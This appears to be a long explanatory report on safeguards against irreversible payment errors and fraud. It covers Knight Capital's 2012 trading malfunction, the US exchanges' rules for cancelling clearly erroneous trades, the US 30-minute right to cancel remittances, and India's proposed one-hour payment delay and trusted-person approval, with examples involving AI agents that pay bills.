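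In both cases, the approvals failed and someone later found the mistake by looking at balances. Citigroup could reverse the $81 trillion entry without anyone else's consent because it was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, according to the bank's statement in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). The bank also said that it could not have executed a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. The first claim is easy to believe, since the sum was more than 1.5 times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500, but a bank can send $894 million, as Citibank did in the Revlon case.

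Holding the Revlon wires overnight might have let Citibank correct its mistake. The lenders would have received their interest a day late, and the bank could have cancelled the rest of the money without asking them. However, the checker found the error by reviewing transactions that had already gone through, so a delay would have helped only if staff had run a similar check on the payments being held.

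Citigroup had ten "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to an internal report described by The Irish Times. A near miss occurs when a bank processes the wrong amount but eventually recovers the money. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures for the industry. Taken literally, the definition covers both an internal entry that a bank corrects the same day and a wire that it recovers after two years in court.

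## Knight Capital's trading error and the rules for cancelling trades

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made about four million unintended share trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Each trade was small and nobody approved any of them, whereas three people approved the single transaction in which Citibank sent out far too much money. A share purchase commits the buyer to pay, though it is not a bank transfer, and stock exchanges have detailed rules on when they will cancel mistaken trades.

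### Old code on one server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm. Its router, a program called SMARS, took in customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent each one to exchanges as one or more "child" orders. For example, it might split a parent order for 1,000 shares into ten child orders for 100 shares each.

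The fault took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked afterwards.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
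4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and on that server the flag still started Power Peg.

Knight had almost an hour and a half to notice the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

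When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders after it had bought or sold enough, because the part of Knight's system that recorded the parent orders as complete did not send that information to the router.

Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

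By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 small customer orders had led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares.

### The cost of trading back

Knight now owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies without owning them, and would have to buy them. The firm could close both positions by making the opposite trades, a form of compensation. Popper (2012), reporting for The New York Times the next day, put the loss from selling the shares at $440 million. The SEC's later figure of $460 million is about 7% of the combined positions.

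Someone who buys 100 shares of a large company by mistake can usually sell them immediately for almost the same price. Knight was trading too much to do that. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight probably bought many shares at prices its own orders had pushed up. The cost of reversing a share trade depends on its size, whereas an instant transfer is final at any size. Anyone who classified Knight's trades one at a time could reasonably have called each of them easy to undo.

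### Which trades the exchange cancelled

An exchange can also cancel a trade if its price was "clearly erroneous", meaning far enough from a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before it. In 2012, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, the price had to differ by 10% for stocks priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50, and 3% for those above $50. For errors that affected twenty or more stocks at once, exchanges used 30%.

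The New York Stock Exchange applied the 30% test to Knight's trades, cancelling those made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% above or below the day's opening price, according to a notice quoted by NPR. Only six of the 154 affected stocks, about 4%, had such trades. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange* gives the cut-off for one of them, Wizzard Software, as $4.68, which implies an opening price of $3.60. A trader who had sold Wizzard shares to Knight at $4.67 kept the money, because only sales at $4.68 or more were cancelled.

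The rule therefore made a large error harder to cancel than a small one. If Knight had made the same mistake in a single $20 stock, a trade 10% away from the reference price would have qualified for cancellation.

Knight asked the SEC for relief on more of the trades the following weekend, and the SEC refused. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told CNBC that "by any definition this was an error", according to an Associated Press report in the Lincoln Daily News (2012). A group of financial firms rescued Knight by buying new shares at $1.50 each, and existing shareholders lost about 70% of their stake.

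### Why exchanges limit cancellation

Joyce was right that the trades were mistakes, but the traders on the other side had made them in good faith and had often acted on them since. Suppose a fund sells $100,000 of shares to Knight and spends the money on shares in another company. If the exchange cancels the sale an hour later, the fund owns both holdings and has to find another $100,000. The price of the shares it wanted to sell may also have fallen. Cancelling four million trades would have caused such problems across the market.

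Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, gave a second reason when she told an industry meeting that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes, and that firms had to be able to bear such costs themselves. A firm that could cancel its worst trades would have less reason to check its software.

The recipient's need for certainty also mattered in Banque Worms, but the exchanges' rule is more predictable than the law Citibank faced. Traders can tell from the price whether a trade might qualify for cancellation, and an official decides the same day or by the next morning.

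### The rules in 2026

Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022) lets a member of the exchange, usually a broker, ask for a review of a trade that resulted from an order it submitted by mistake. The member must file a written complaint within 30 minutes of the trade. Nasdaq notifies the other side and generally decides within 30 minutes of receiving the complaint, or by the start of the next trading day at the latest. The other side can supply evidence and appeal, but Nasdaq doesn't need its consent. Nasdaq charges $250 for each unsuccessful complaint after the first two in a month.

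If an error as long as Knight's ran from 9:30 to 10:15 and the firm complained the moment it ended, the trades from the first fifteen minutes would already be past the deadline. However, an exchange can review eligible trades on its own initiative.

Since 2022, few trades made during the main session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., have been eligible for cancellation. Exchanges now rely on price bands, introduced in 2013 under a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down. A stock trading at $20 might have bands at $18 and $22, and the exchanges' systems will not execute a trade outside them. If the price stays at the edge of a band, trading pauses for five minutes. In a filing published in the Federal Register (2022), the New York Stock Exchange argued that bands could offer better protection than cancellation because they prevent bad trades. It also said traders wanted certainty that a trade within the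 bands would stand.

The Texas Stock Exchange confirmed in TXSE's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), a notice from July, that its rule matches those of other US exchanges. A trade in the main session is open to review only if:

- the bands do not cover the stock, or were not available at the time
- a fault in the exchange's own systems let the trade through outside the bands
- the trade took place after the stock's main exchange had halted trading
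- the reference price was wrong, for example after a company split its shares

*11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, covers trades made away from exchanges. It adds an exception for a broker's own technology fault, but again only if the trade fell outside the bands. The minimum distances from the reference price are now as follows.

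| Trade under review | Main session, stock without price bands | Outside the main session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock priced up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Stock priced above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Stock priced above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| Event affecting 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| Event affecting 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Cancellation still matters at night because the price bands do not operate then. In April 2026, the SEC approved 23-hour trading on Nasdaq under a plan that extended the cancellation rules to the new night session (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2026).

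If Knight made the same error today, it could probably cancel even fewer trades. The bands move with recent prices, so a stock can climb 30% over 45 minutes without any trade falling outside them. The bands and pauses would slow such a climb, but they limit the price of each trade, so Knight could still buy far too many shares at permitted prices.

### Why nobody could have approved each order

Most of these trades were final as soon as they happened, so the rule under test would require a person to approve each one. Four million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,480 a second. At five seconds per trade, one reviewer would need 231 days without a break to approve them all, and keeping pace would take about 7,400 reviewers. Knight's normal business was also too fast for human approval. Six weeks before the error, Joyce (2012) told Congress that Knight could execute more than 10 million trades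 on an active day, which is more than 420 a second over a session of six and a half hours.

Having a person approve the 212 customer orders would not have prevented the error. The orders were genuine, and a careful reviewer would have accepted them all. The error arose afterwards, when the router turned each order into an average of nearly 19,000 trades. A cancellation period would not have suited these orders either, since prices would have moved while they waited.

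The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had already introduced a different safeguard, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the exchange if its price or size is outside set limits, or if it appears to be a duplicate. They must also block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset total credit or capital limit.

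The rule had applied to Knight for about a year. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 error, in the agency's first case under the rule.

The SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router, and said its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Exchanges can also block orders themselves. Under a rule that MIAX Pearl filed with the SEC in 2025, a broker can ask the exchange to block all the broker's new orders for up to the rest of the day. This works even if the broker's staff can't find the fault, but someone still has to make the request.

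### A limit on the total

Dividing Knight's totals by the number of trades and by the 2,700 seconds shows how small each trade was.

| | Total | Average per trade | Average per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | 397 million | 99 | 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $1,660 | $2.5 million |
| Loss | $460 million | $115 | $170,000 |

A limit of $10,000 per order would have let the average trade through. Knight would have needed a limit below $1,660 to block it, and that would also have stopped a customer from buying 100 shares at $20. Knight's one limit on single orders capped how far their price could be from the market price, but it did not apply to these 212 orders.

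A limit on the total would have stopped the trading quickly. At the average pace, the unwanted positions would have reached the account's $2 million limit in less than a second, after about 1,200 trades. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000. The router probably traded more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at a tenth of the average pace, the limit would have stopped it in about eight seconds. At the average pace, a $200 million limit would have stopped the trading in under a minute and a half, with a loss of about $14 million on the same assumption.

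The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that pays bills. Any threshold on single bank transfers, such as the one in India's proposed one-hour delay, can miss a large sum split into small payments. If the New Mexico manufacturer also set a daily limit of $5,000, the bank or payment software could block the twenty-sixth payment of $200 and ask the owner whether to continue. The owner would get one request listing the day's payments together, and could see from the pattern that something was wrong. The firm would still have to recover the first $5,000, and it would have to raise the limit on days when it owed a supplier $20,000.

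## The thirty-minute right to cancel a remittance in the United States

A consumer in the United States who sends money abroad can generally cancel within 30 minutes of paying, unless the recipient has already received the money. If the consumer cancels in time, the transfer company must refund the full amount, including fees. The consumer doesn't have to give a reason or, as under the stock exchanges' rules, show that something went wrong.

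### Which transfers the right covers

The right is part of Regulation E, the federal rules on consumers' electronic payments, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* (2012) explains that "remittance" legally includes most electronic transfers from US consumers to people or businesses in other countries, such as a tuition payment to a foreign university, and not only the money migrants send to relatives, as the word is often used. The definition excludes transfers of $15 or less. It also excludes payments by businesses, so the New Mexico manufacturer would not have this right even if its supplier were in Mexico.

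The rule applies to banks, credit unions and money transmitters such as Western Union, but exempts those that send 500 or fewer remittances a year. The limit was 100 until the CFPB raised it in 2020. About 80% of the banks that offered remittances fell below the original limit, according to the CFPB's *Remittance Rule Assessment Report* (2018). The exemption covered few transfers, because money transmitters and similar firms handled more than 95% of all transfers.

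### How a sender cancels

The 30 minutes start when the sender hands over cash or authorises the payment. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers*, the sender can cancel orally or in writing, and has to identify the transfer, for example with the confirmation code. A sender who paid at a grocery store that acts as the provider's agent can cancel by telling the store. The credit union RBFCU's *Notice for Error Resolution and/or Cancellation of an International Wire Remittance Transfer* gives customers a number to call.

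A provider can't shorten the thirty-minute period by closing for the day. If a branch closes at 5 p.m., the provider can take cancellations by phone after closing or stop accepting transfers at 4:30. The provider has three business days to make the refund, which includes fees that other companies charged for the transfer and, where the law allows, taxes.

The right ends when the recipient collects the cash or the money reaches the recipient's account. Until then, a money transmitter can usually tell its agent abroad not to pay. Afterwards, someone would have to take the money back from the recipient, or the provider would have to bear the loss.

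A recipient can end the sender's right to cancel by collecting the money quickly. A sender who realises after ten minutes that they have been scammed can cancel without proving fraud, unless the scammer has already collected the money.

Senders can also report some errors, such as money that never arrived, for up to 180 days after the promised delivery date. This generally doesn't cover the sender's own mistakes, like a wrong account number. If a person or an AI agent makes a mistake in the instruction, cancellation is usually the only remedy the rule offers.

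### Transfers scheduled in advance

A separate section of the CFPB's *Remittance Rule* (2012) covers transfers that the sender schedules at least three business days ahead. The sender can cancel these until three business days before the transfer date. For example, someone who schedules a transfer on Monday for the following Monday has until Wednesday to cancel.

The CFPB reasoned that the purpose of a scheduled transfer could disappear before the transfer was made, so a cancellation period of 30 minutes after scheduling was too short. It also rejected a period of 30 minutes after the transfer itself, because the sender might not know what time of day the provider would send the money.

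The two rules leave a gap. A consumer who authorises a payment on Wednesday for Friday is too late to use the rule for scheduled transfers, so they have only 30 minutes on Wednesday to cancel. The provider may still have the money on Thursday, but it no longer has to cancel the payment.

### From one business day to 30 minutes

The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law passed in 2010, required regulators to write rules on cancelling remittances but did not set a period. In the Federal Register (2011), the Federal Reserve proposed one business day. It had found that some providers already let senders cancel at any time before the recipient collected the money. Texas law gave customers 30 minutes if they had not left the premises.

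A long cancellation period was difficult for bank wires because senders generally can't cancel on their own once the bank has accepted the order. The Federal Reserve expected banks to hold the money until the cancellation period had passed, so a one-day period would have delayed everyone's wires by a day.

The CFPB took over the rule in July 2011, along with the responses to the proposal. Consumer groups supported a cancellation period of one business day, but suggested studying when people cancelled, since a shorter period might protect them well enough. Many banks and other providers opposed the right or wanted a shorter period, such as an hour or the 30 minutes used in Texas. Some wanted an exemption for wires, and others suggested letting senders give up the right in return for having the money sent immediately. A regional Federal Reserve Bank argued that senders would be less careful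 about the details they gave if they could cancel.

In its final rule, the CFPB chose 30 minutes, which it thought would give senders time to check the receipt without much delay. It was also concerned that a long period would give money transmitters with their own agent networks an unfair advantage over banks, because those transmitters were less likely to hold transfers until the period ended. The CFPB dropped the Texas condition about staying on the premises, and it did not adopt the exemption for wires or the option to give up the right. The rule took effect in October 2013.

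### Exchange rates and fees

One provider warned that senders would use the right to cancel to get better exchange rates. Suppose someone pays $500 to send 8,500 Mexican pesos, at 17 pesos to the dollar. If the rate rises to 17.34 before the deadline, the sender can cancel, pay $500 again and send 170 more pesos, worth about $10. If the rate falls, the sender does nothing and keeps the original rate. The provider therefore loses money when the rate rises and has no matching gain when it falls.

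The shorter period greatly reduces this risk. If exchange rates move randomly, the typical change grows with the square root of time, so the change over half an hour is about a seventh of the change over 24 hours. For a currency that typically moves 0.7% in a day, the value of a $500 transfer would typically change by about 50 cents in half an hour, compared with $3.50 in a day. Few senders would cancel and start again to save 50 cents.

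Providers also objected to giving full refunds. A trade association wanted them to be allowed to charge $45 for stopping a transfer, which is more than a fifth of a $200 remittance. The CFPB rejected such charges because senders might not cancel if it cost them money. It pointed out that providers could reduce the risk of losing fees by sending the transfer after the 30 minutes had passed. The agency had shortened the period to limit delays but still expected some providers to hold the money.

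The cancellation period is still 30 minutes in 2026. The CFPB proposed a narrow change to disclosures in September 2024 and withdrew several guidance documents in May 2025, according to its *Remittance transfers*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda* (2025) explains that the proposed change concerns the information on receipts about contacting the CFPB and state regulators. The agency planned to finish the change in November 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026).

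### How often senders cancel

Consumer groups had suggested that the CFPB study when people cancel, and it did so in its 2018 assessment. Among the larger providers whose records it examined, senders cancelled between 1.4% and 4.5% of transfers, with an average of 1.8%. In an industry survey that included more small banks and credit unions, the average was only 0.29%. Neither source was representative of the whole market.

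About 30% of cancellations came within 15 minutes of the transfer's start, and roughly another 10% came in the next 15. The remaining 60% came after the legal period had ended, when providers cancelled voluntarily. With an average cancellation rate of 1.8%, these shares suggest that senders cancelled about seven in every 1,000 transfers within 30 minutes.

The early cluster of cancellations fits the CFPB's idea that people would find mistakes when they read the receipt, though the agency did not report why people cancelled. The agency also left out many cancellations recorded in under a minute, because staff might have been correcting their own typing errors.

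About a quarter of cancellations came a day or more after the transfer began, so a one-day period might have covered around three-quarters of them, compared with 40% for the 30-minute period. But these late cancellations were possible only because the provider agreed and could still return the money. If banks had responded to a one-day right by holding every wire for a day, the extra protection would have meant much longer delays.

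The CFPB had no reliable figures from before the rule, so it could not tell how many of these senders could have canceled without it. In a trade association's 2017 survey, 79% of responding banks said they had received no cancellations since the rule took effect.

### Providers that hold the money

In the industry survey, 35 of 43 banks and credit unions said they sometimes held transfers for 30 minutes so they could still cancel them, as did 11 of 24 money transmitters and similar firms. The CFPB could not find out what share of transfers these firms held. Some banks already sent all their wires together at the end of the day, so the rule would have added no delay for most of their customers.

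If seven senders in 1,000 cancel, holding every transfer for the thirty-minute period delays about 140 other transfers for each one cancelled, a total of 70 hours of waiting. Much of that delay may be harmless, since a relative who plans to collect cash in the evening loses nothing if it becomes available at 2:30 instead of 2:00. But half an hour could matter a great deal to someone waiting at a hospital to pay for treatment.

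The survey also found that recipients got 23% of transfers within 30 minutes, so the right to cancel those transfers ended before the full 30 minutes. The CFPB suggested that the rule might do little harm to people who need speed, because they could choose a provider that didn't hold transfers. The CFPB had not adopted the proposal to let senders trade the right for speed, but senders who choose a faster provider make much the same trade, because they give up most of the cancellation period. India's proposed one-hour delay, by contrast, would make the hold mandatory.

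### One transfer with two payout times

Suppose a woman in Albuquerque wants to send $500 to her brother's bank account in Mexico. At 2:00 p.m. on a Monday she pays the $500 and an $8 fee, but by mistake she has selected a former landlord from her list of saved recipients. She notices the error twelve minutes later, when she reads the receipt.

| Time | Instant payout | Payout held for 30 minutes |
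| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:00 p.m. | She pays $508 | She pays $508 |
| 2:01 p.m. | The money reaches the landlord's account and her right ends | The provider still has the money |
| 2:12 p.m. | She calls, but it is too late to cancel | She calls and cancels |
| By Thursday | She has no right to a refund and has to ask the landlord for the money | The provider refunds $508 |

If she had noticed at 2:45, the hold would not have helped, because the provider would have released the money at 2:30. If she had sent cash for collection and the landlord had not yet picked it up, she could have cancelled until 2:30 without a hold.

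The right to cancel lasts for 30 minutes or until payout, whichever comes first. It helps only if the sender notices the mistake and contacts the provider within that time. With an instant payout, the sender had about a minute to do so.

Her receipt would state the right to cancel in both cases. Software that relied on this notice to apply the rule under test would treat both transfers as cancellable and send them without human approval. To tell them apart, it would need information on how quickly the provider would pay the landlord, which the law does not set.

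Instant payouts may become more common. Winokur Munk (2026), in *What RTP and FedNow rule changes mean for cross-border payments*, reported that FedNow and RTP, another US instant payment system, were beginning to move towards faster international transfers. If a covered transfer can arrive abroad in seconds, the sender's bank can either hold it for half an hour or let the right to cancel expire almost immediately.

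A half-hour hold would do little to help someone whose AI agent sends the $500 at 3 a.m. The agent could schedule the transfer a week ahead to give its owner a better chance to cancel, if the brother can wait that long.

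## India's proposed one-hour delay and the approval rule that followed

In April 2026, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), proposed holding many transfers between bank accounts for an hour so that the payer could cancel them. The hold was twice as long as the US cancellation period for remittances, and the recipient could not have ended it early by collecting the money. In November, RBI published draft rules that reportedly drop the mandatory hour. Customers could instead name another person to approve their large transfers, and a transfer would fail if that person did not respond.

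### Fraud that the payer authorises

Criminals in India now rarely take over accounts, according to *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), the RBI discussion paper that proposed the delay. Most fraud there is authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim makes the payment. A caller might pose as a police officer or imitate a relative's voice to persuade the victim to log in and confirm a transfer. The transfer passes the bank's security checks, which verify that the right customer is paying.

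The money usually arrives within moments, and criminals quickly move it through "mule" accounts, which other people have opened for them or lent to them. Victims recover little of it. RBI took the figures below from the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal, where victims in India report online fraud. The last column shows the average value per case.

| Year | Reported digital payment frauds | Value | Average per case |
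| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 260,000 | ₹5.5 billion | ₹21,000 |
| 2022 | 690,000 | ₹22.9 billion | ₹33,000 |
| 2023 | 1.31 million | ₹74.7 billion | ₹57,000 |
| 2024 | 2.4 million | ₹228.5 billion | ₹95,000 |
| 2025 | 2.8 million | ₹229.3 billion | ₹82,000 |

The value of reported fraud rose about 42-fold in four years. The value of all digital payments has grown by about 13% a year over the past decade, so growth in payments explains very little of the increase. Some of the increase may have occurred because victims became more likely to report fraud. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of cases rose by 17%, while their total value hardly changed.

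### How the hour would have worked

RBI began by distinguishing payments to merchants from transfers between accounts. Banks and payment companies check merchants before they can take electronic payments, and payment networks usually offer chargebacks. Account transfers have no comparable safeguard. RBI's reasoning is close to that behind the rule under test, since both leave reversible payments alone and call for a check on the rest. However, the first check RBI suggested was a cancellation period, which would make those transfers reversible for an hour without requiring anyone's approval.

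The delay would have applied to individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships. Suppose a retired teacher in Pune gets a call from a man who claims to work for her bank. He says her savings are at risk unless she moves ₹180,000 to a "safe" account, and she makes the transfer at 3 p.m. Under the proposal, her bank would:

1. provisionally debit her account, so that she could not spend the same money elsewhere
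2. hold the payment until 4 p.m. and let her cancel it for any reason
3. ask her to reconfirm if the payment looked unusual, and explain what seemed suspicious
4. send the money at 4 p.m. if she had not cancelled

RBI said the payment would go ahead if the customer reviewed the warning and still wanted to proceed. It did not specify what the bank should do if the customer did not reply to a request to reconfirm.

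RBI expected the pause to give victims time to think, which scammers try to prevent by creating urgency and keeping up the pressure. An hour might be long enough to call a relative. RBI also cited the "golden hour", the idea that the first hour after a fraud matters most because criminals move the money on so quickly. But that idea concerns money that has already left the payer's bank. During the proposed delay the money would still be there, so the benefit would depend on how many victims recognise the scam within an hour, and RBI gave no figure for this.

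Some scams last much longer than an hour. In a "digital arrest", criminals posing as police or other officials convince the victim that they are under investigation, and may keep them on a video call for hours or days. Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) pointed out that a short delay may have limited impact on such scams. Business Standard's editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) reported more than 21,900 digital arrest complaints, involving ₹6.47 billion, between January and August 2026. That is about ₹295,000 per complaint, more than three times the average for all digital payment fraud in 2025. But if total fraud continued at its 2025 rate, digital arrests accounted for only about 4% of the money. The one-hour delay could still have been useful against quicker scams.

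The RBI also considered a hold at the recipient's bank, which would be a second defence if the victim did not cancel in time. It suggested holding payments only at the payer's bank because that would be easier to put in place.

### The ₹10,000 threshold

The delay would have applied to transfers above ₹10,000, or roughly $100. According to the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), payments above that amount made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but about 98.5% of their value.

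| Size of payment | Cases | Value | Average per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above ₹10,000 | 1.26 million | ₹225.9 billion | ₹179,000 |
| ₹10,000 or less | 1.54 million | ₹3.4 billion | ₹2,200 |

The threshold would have left more than half of the cases without a delay, but these involved very little of the money.

RBI also reported that payments above ₹50,000 made up nearly 92% of the value of fraud. Banks asked for a threshold of ₹25,000, according to Angel One's *Banks Support RBI Proposal for 1-Hour Digital Payment Delay* (2026), a broker's summary of news reports. This change would have reduced protection only slightly, because by RBI's figures a ₹25,000 threshold would still have covered between 92% and 98.5% of the value. It is harder to tell how much inconvenience the change would have saved, because RBI did not report how many legitimate transfers exceed either threshold. Its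 paper therefore doesn't give enough information to work out how many people would have waited for each fraud the delay stopped.

The percentages also come from a time when scammers had no reason to split payments. The teacher's ₹180,000 would take nineteen payments of just under ₹10,000, and a scammer who has her on the phone can ask for them one after another. RBI is working on a system that would give the payer's bank a risk score for each recipient before a payment goes out, and Moneylife suggested it could help detect splitting. Applying the threshold to the total sent to one recipient in a day would be simpler.

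### Trusted payees and other exemptions

RBI proposed exempting all merchant payments, cheques, and recurring payments that the customer had already agreed to, such as loan instalments. Payers could also waive the delay for a single urgent transfer, or add a recipient to a list of trusted payees to exempt all payments to them. The proposed delay covered existing recipients as well as new ones, although Moneylife described it as applying to new recipients. Payments to a landlord whom the customer had paid every month for ten years would still have been subject to the delay until the customer added the landlord to the list.

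The option to waive the delay was probably the proposal's greatest weakness. RBI acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to use it. A scammer who has convinced the teacher to send ₹180,000 could also tell her to mark the transfer as urgent, and the money would leave at once.

A list of trusted payees has the same problem if a customer can add to it immediately. According to Moneylife, scammers already convince victims to register their accounts in advance so that the later payment looks legitimate to the bank. RBI's paper proposed a 24-hour wait before a customer could change the person who approves their payments, but no similar wait for adding a trusted payee.

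A list of payees would catch only some of an AI agent's mistakes. Suppose a shop owner in Pune uses an agent to pay ten regular suppliers, all on the list. If the agent accepts a forged invoice with a new account number, the payment waits for an hour. But if it pays a real supplier ₹500,000 instead of ₹50,000, or pays the same invoice twice, the money leaves immediately. The list also offers no protection if the agent can add payees itself.

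The RBI also noted that banks would have to build systems to queue and cancel payments, and that customers used to instant transfers might not understand why some were delayed. It acknowledged that a delay conflicts with the purpose of an instant payment system, but thought visible safeguards would reassure people new to digital payments.

### More selective checks

RBI cited the UK and Singapore as precedents, but both delay payments only in particular circumstances. British banks can hold a payment only if they suspect fraud. RBI gave the limit on these holds as 72 hours, but the UK regulations allow four business days, so a payment ordered on a Friday could be held until the following Thursday.

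This approach spares most customers a delay and gives the bank days to investigate, possibly by contacting the recipient's bank or the police. But the bank must first notice something suspicious. If the teacher often moved large sums between her own accounts, a transfer of ₹180,000 might not stand out, whereas RBI's one-hour delay would have applied to it anyway.

In Singapore, the delay depends on recent activity in the account. According to RBI, banks must impose a waiting period of at least 12 hours after a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important login details or makes a first transfer to a new payee. The bank may block or limit outgoing payments during that time. The first two triggers mainly protect against criminals who have stolen login details, a type of fraud that RBI considers negligible in India. The third is more relevant to people like the teacher,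 and 12 hours would give her much more time to speak to someone she trusts.

RBI gave no evidence that the UK or Singapore rules had reduced fraud. Both rules work alongside other measures, so a fall in fraud after either one began would not by itself show that the delay caused it.

RBI also proposed that banks cap the total paid into a customer's account at ₹2.5 million a year or less, unless the customer had shown a genuine need to receive more. Any money above the cap would appear in the account, but the customer could not use it until they had satisfied the bank that the payment was genuine. If they did not do so within about 30 days, the bank would send the money back.

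Under that proposal, a payment could be reversed without the recipient's consent, even after it reached the recipient's bank. The money would go back by default, so the victim would not have to notice the fraud within an hour. However, a mule account with a ₹2.5 million cap could receive thirteen payments as large as the teacher's before the check applied, and criminals could spread the money over several accounts.

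### What banks wanted instead

Bankers broadly backed the delay, according to Rediff's *RBI UPI Delay Plan Gets Banker Backing* (2026). An executive at a payments technology company said it was technically feasible but would require changes at several levels, because companies had designed their systems to make payments as smooth as possible.

Outlook Business' *Banks pitch yes/no alert for risky UPI payments to fight frauds* reported that many banks preferred to show customers a yes-or-no prompt before certain suspicious payments, and worried that delaying every transfer would push people back towards cash. The two reports are compatible, since a bank might accept a delay but prefer something less disruptive.

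The prompt is a form of human approval, but the scammer has already deceived the person who would answer it. The teacher has chosen the recipient, entered the amount and confirmed the payment, all because she believes the caller. She would probably press "yes" too, especially if he told her to expect the question.

Bansal (2026), a former chief executive of RBI's Innovation Hub, opposed the delay altogether in *Don't Build Speed Bumps on India's Digital Expressway*. Bansal argued that the delay treated a symptom of the real problems, which were mule accounts and banks' weak checks on customers' identities. Closing mule accounts would make it harder for scammers to collect their proceeds, however long the scam lasted, but it would not help someone whose AI agent had paid an honest recipient by mistake.

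### Approval by a trusted person

The RBI published its draft rules on 23 November 2026. The April paper had suggested that a trusted person approve transfers above ₹50,000 for customers aged 70 or over and for people with disabilities, who could opt out after a 24-hour wait. The draft would instead let any customer choose to require this approval and set their own threshold.

*RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) cites unnamed reports that RBI also dropped the mandatory hour. Mithun MK's *RBI draft mandates 'Stop Switch' to curb payment fraud* says the draft responds to public feedback on the April paper, so the banks' concerns may have played a part. But IANS's long account of the draft, *RBI proposes 'Stop Switch' for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026), includes no explanation from RBI for dropping the delay.

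Suppose the teacher names her daughter as her trusted person and sets a threshold of ₹50,000. Both must agree to the arrangement. When the teacher tries to send ₹180,000, the bank notifies her daughter of the amount, the recipient's name, account number and mobile number, and any note the teacher has added. The bank makes the transfer if the daughter approves it within an hour, and rejects it if she refuses or doesn't answer. The daughter can't see her mother's balance or use the account, and she isn't liable for the payments.

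Both proposals involve an hour's wait, but they can lead to opposite results.

| What happens | April delay | November draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher believes the caller, and her daughter refuses | The daughter is not asked, and the money leaves after an hour | The bank rejects the transfer |
| Nobody responds | The money leaves after an hour | The bank rejects the transfer |
| The caller persuades the teacher to mark the payment as urgent | The money leaves at once | The daughter still has to approve |
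| The payment is genuine, but the daughter is on a flight | The money leaves after an hour, or at once if the teacher waives the delay | The bank rejects the transfer |

The main advantage, as RBI had argued in April, is that the scammer is unlikely to be pressuring the trusted person too. Citibank's three approvers shared a false belief, but the daughter has not heard the caller's story. She might still approve the transfer if her mother repeats the story convincingly, or if the scammer dictated a note saying "house repairs".

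The daughter would also see far fewer requests than the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. If her mother makes three transfers a year above ₹50,000, each one will be unusual enough to justify a phone call. If the threshold were ₹500, the daughter might receive several requests a day and start approving them without looking.

A scammer could try to persuade the teacher to replace her daughter with an accomplice. The draft makes this harder by making customers wait 24 hours before they can activate or change the arrangement, Yadav reports in *RBI Eyes 'Stop Switch' For Bank Accounts*. The scammer would have to keep the teacher convinced for a day, during which she might talk to someone else.

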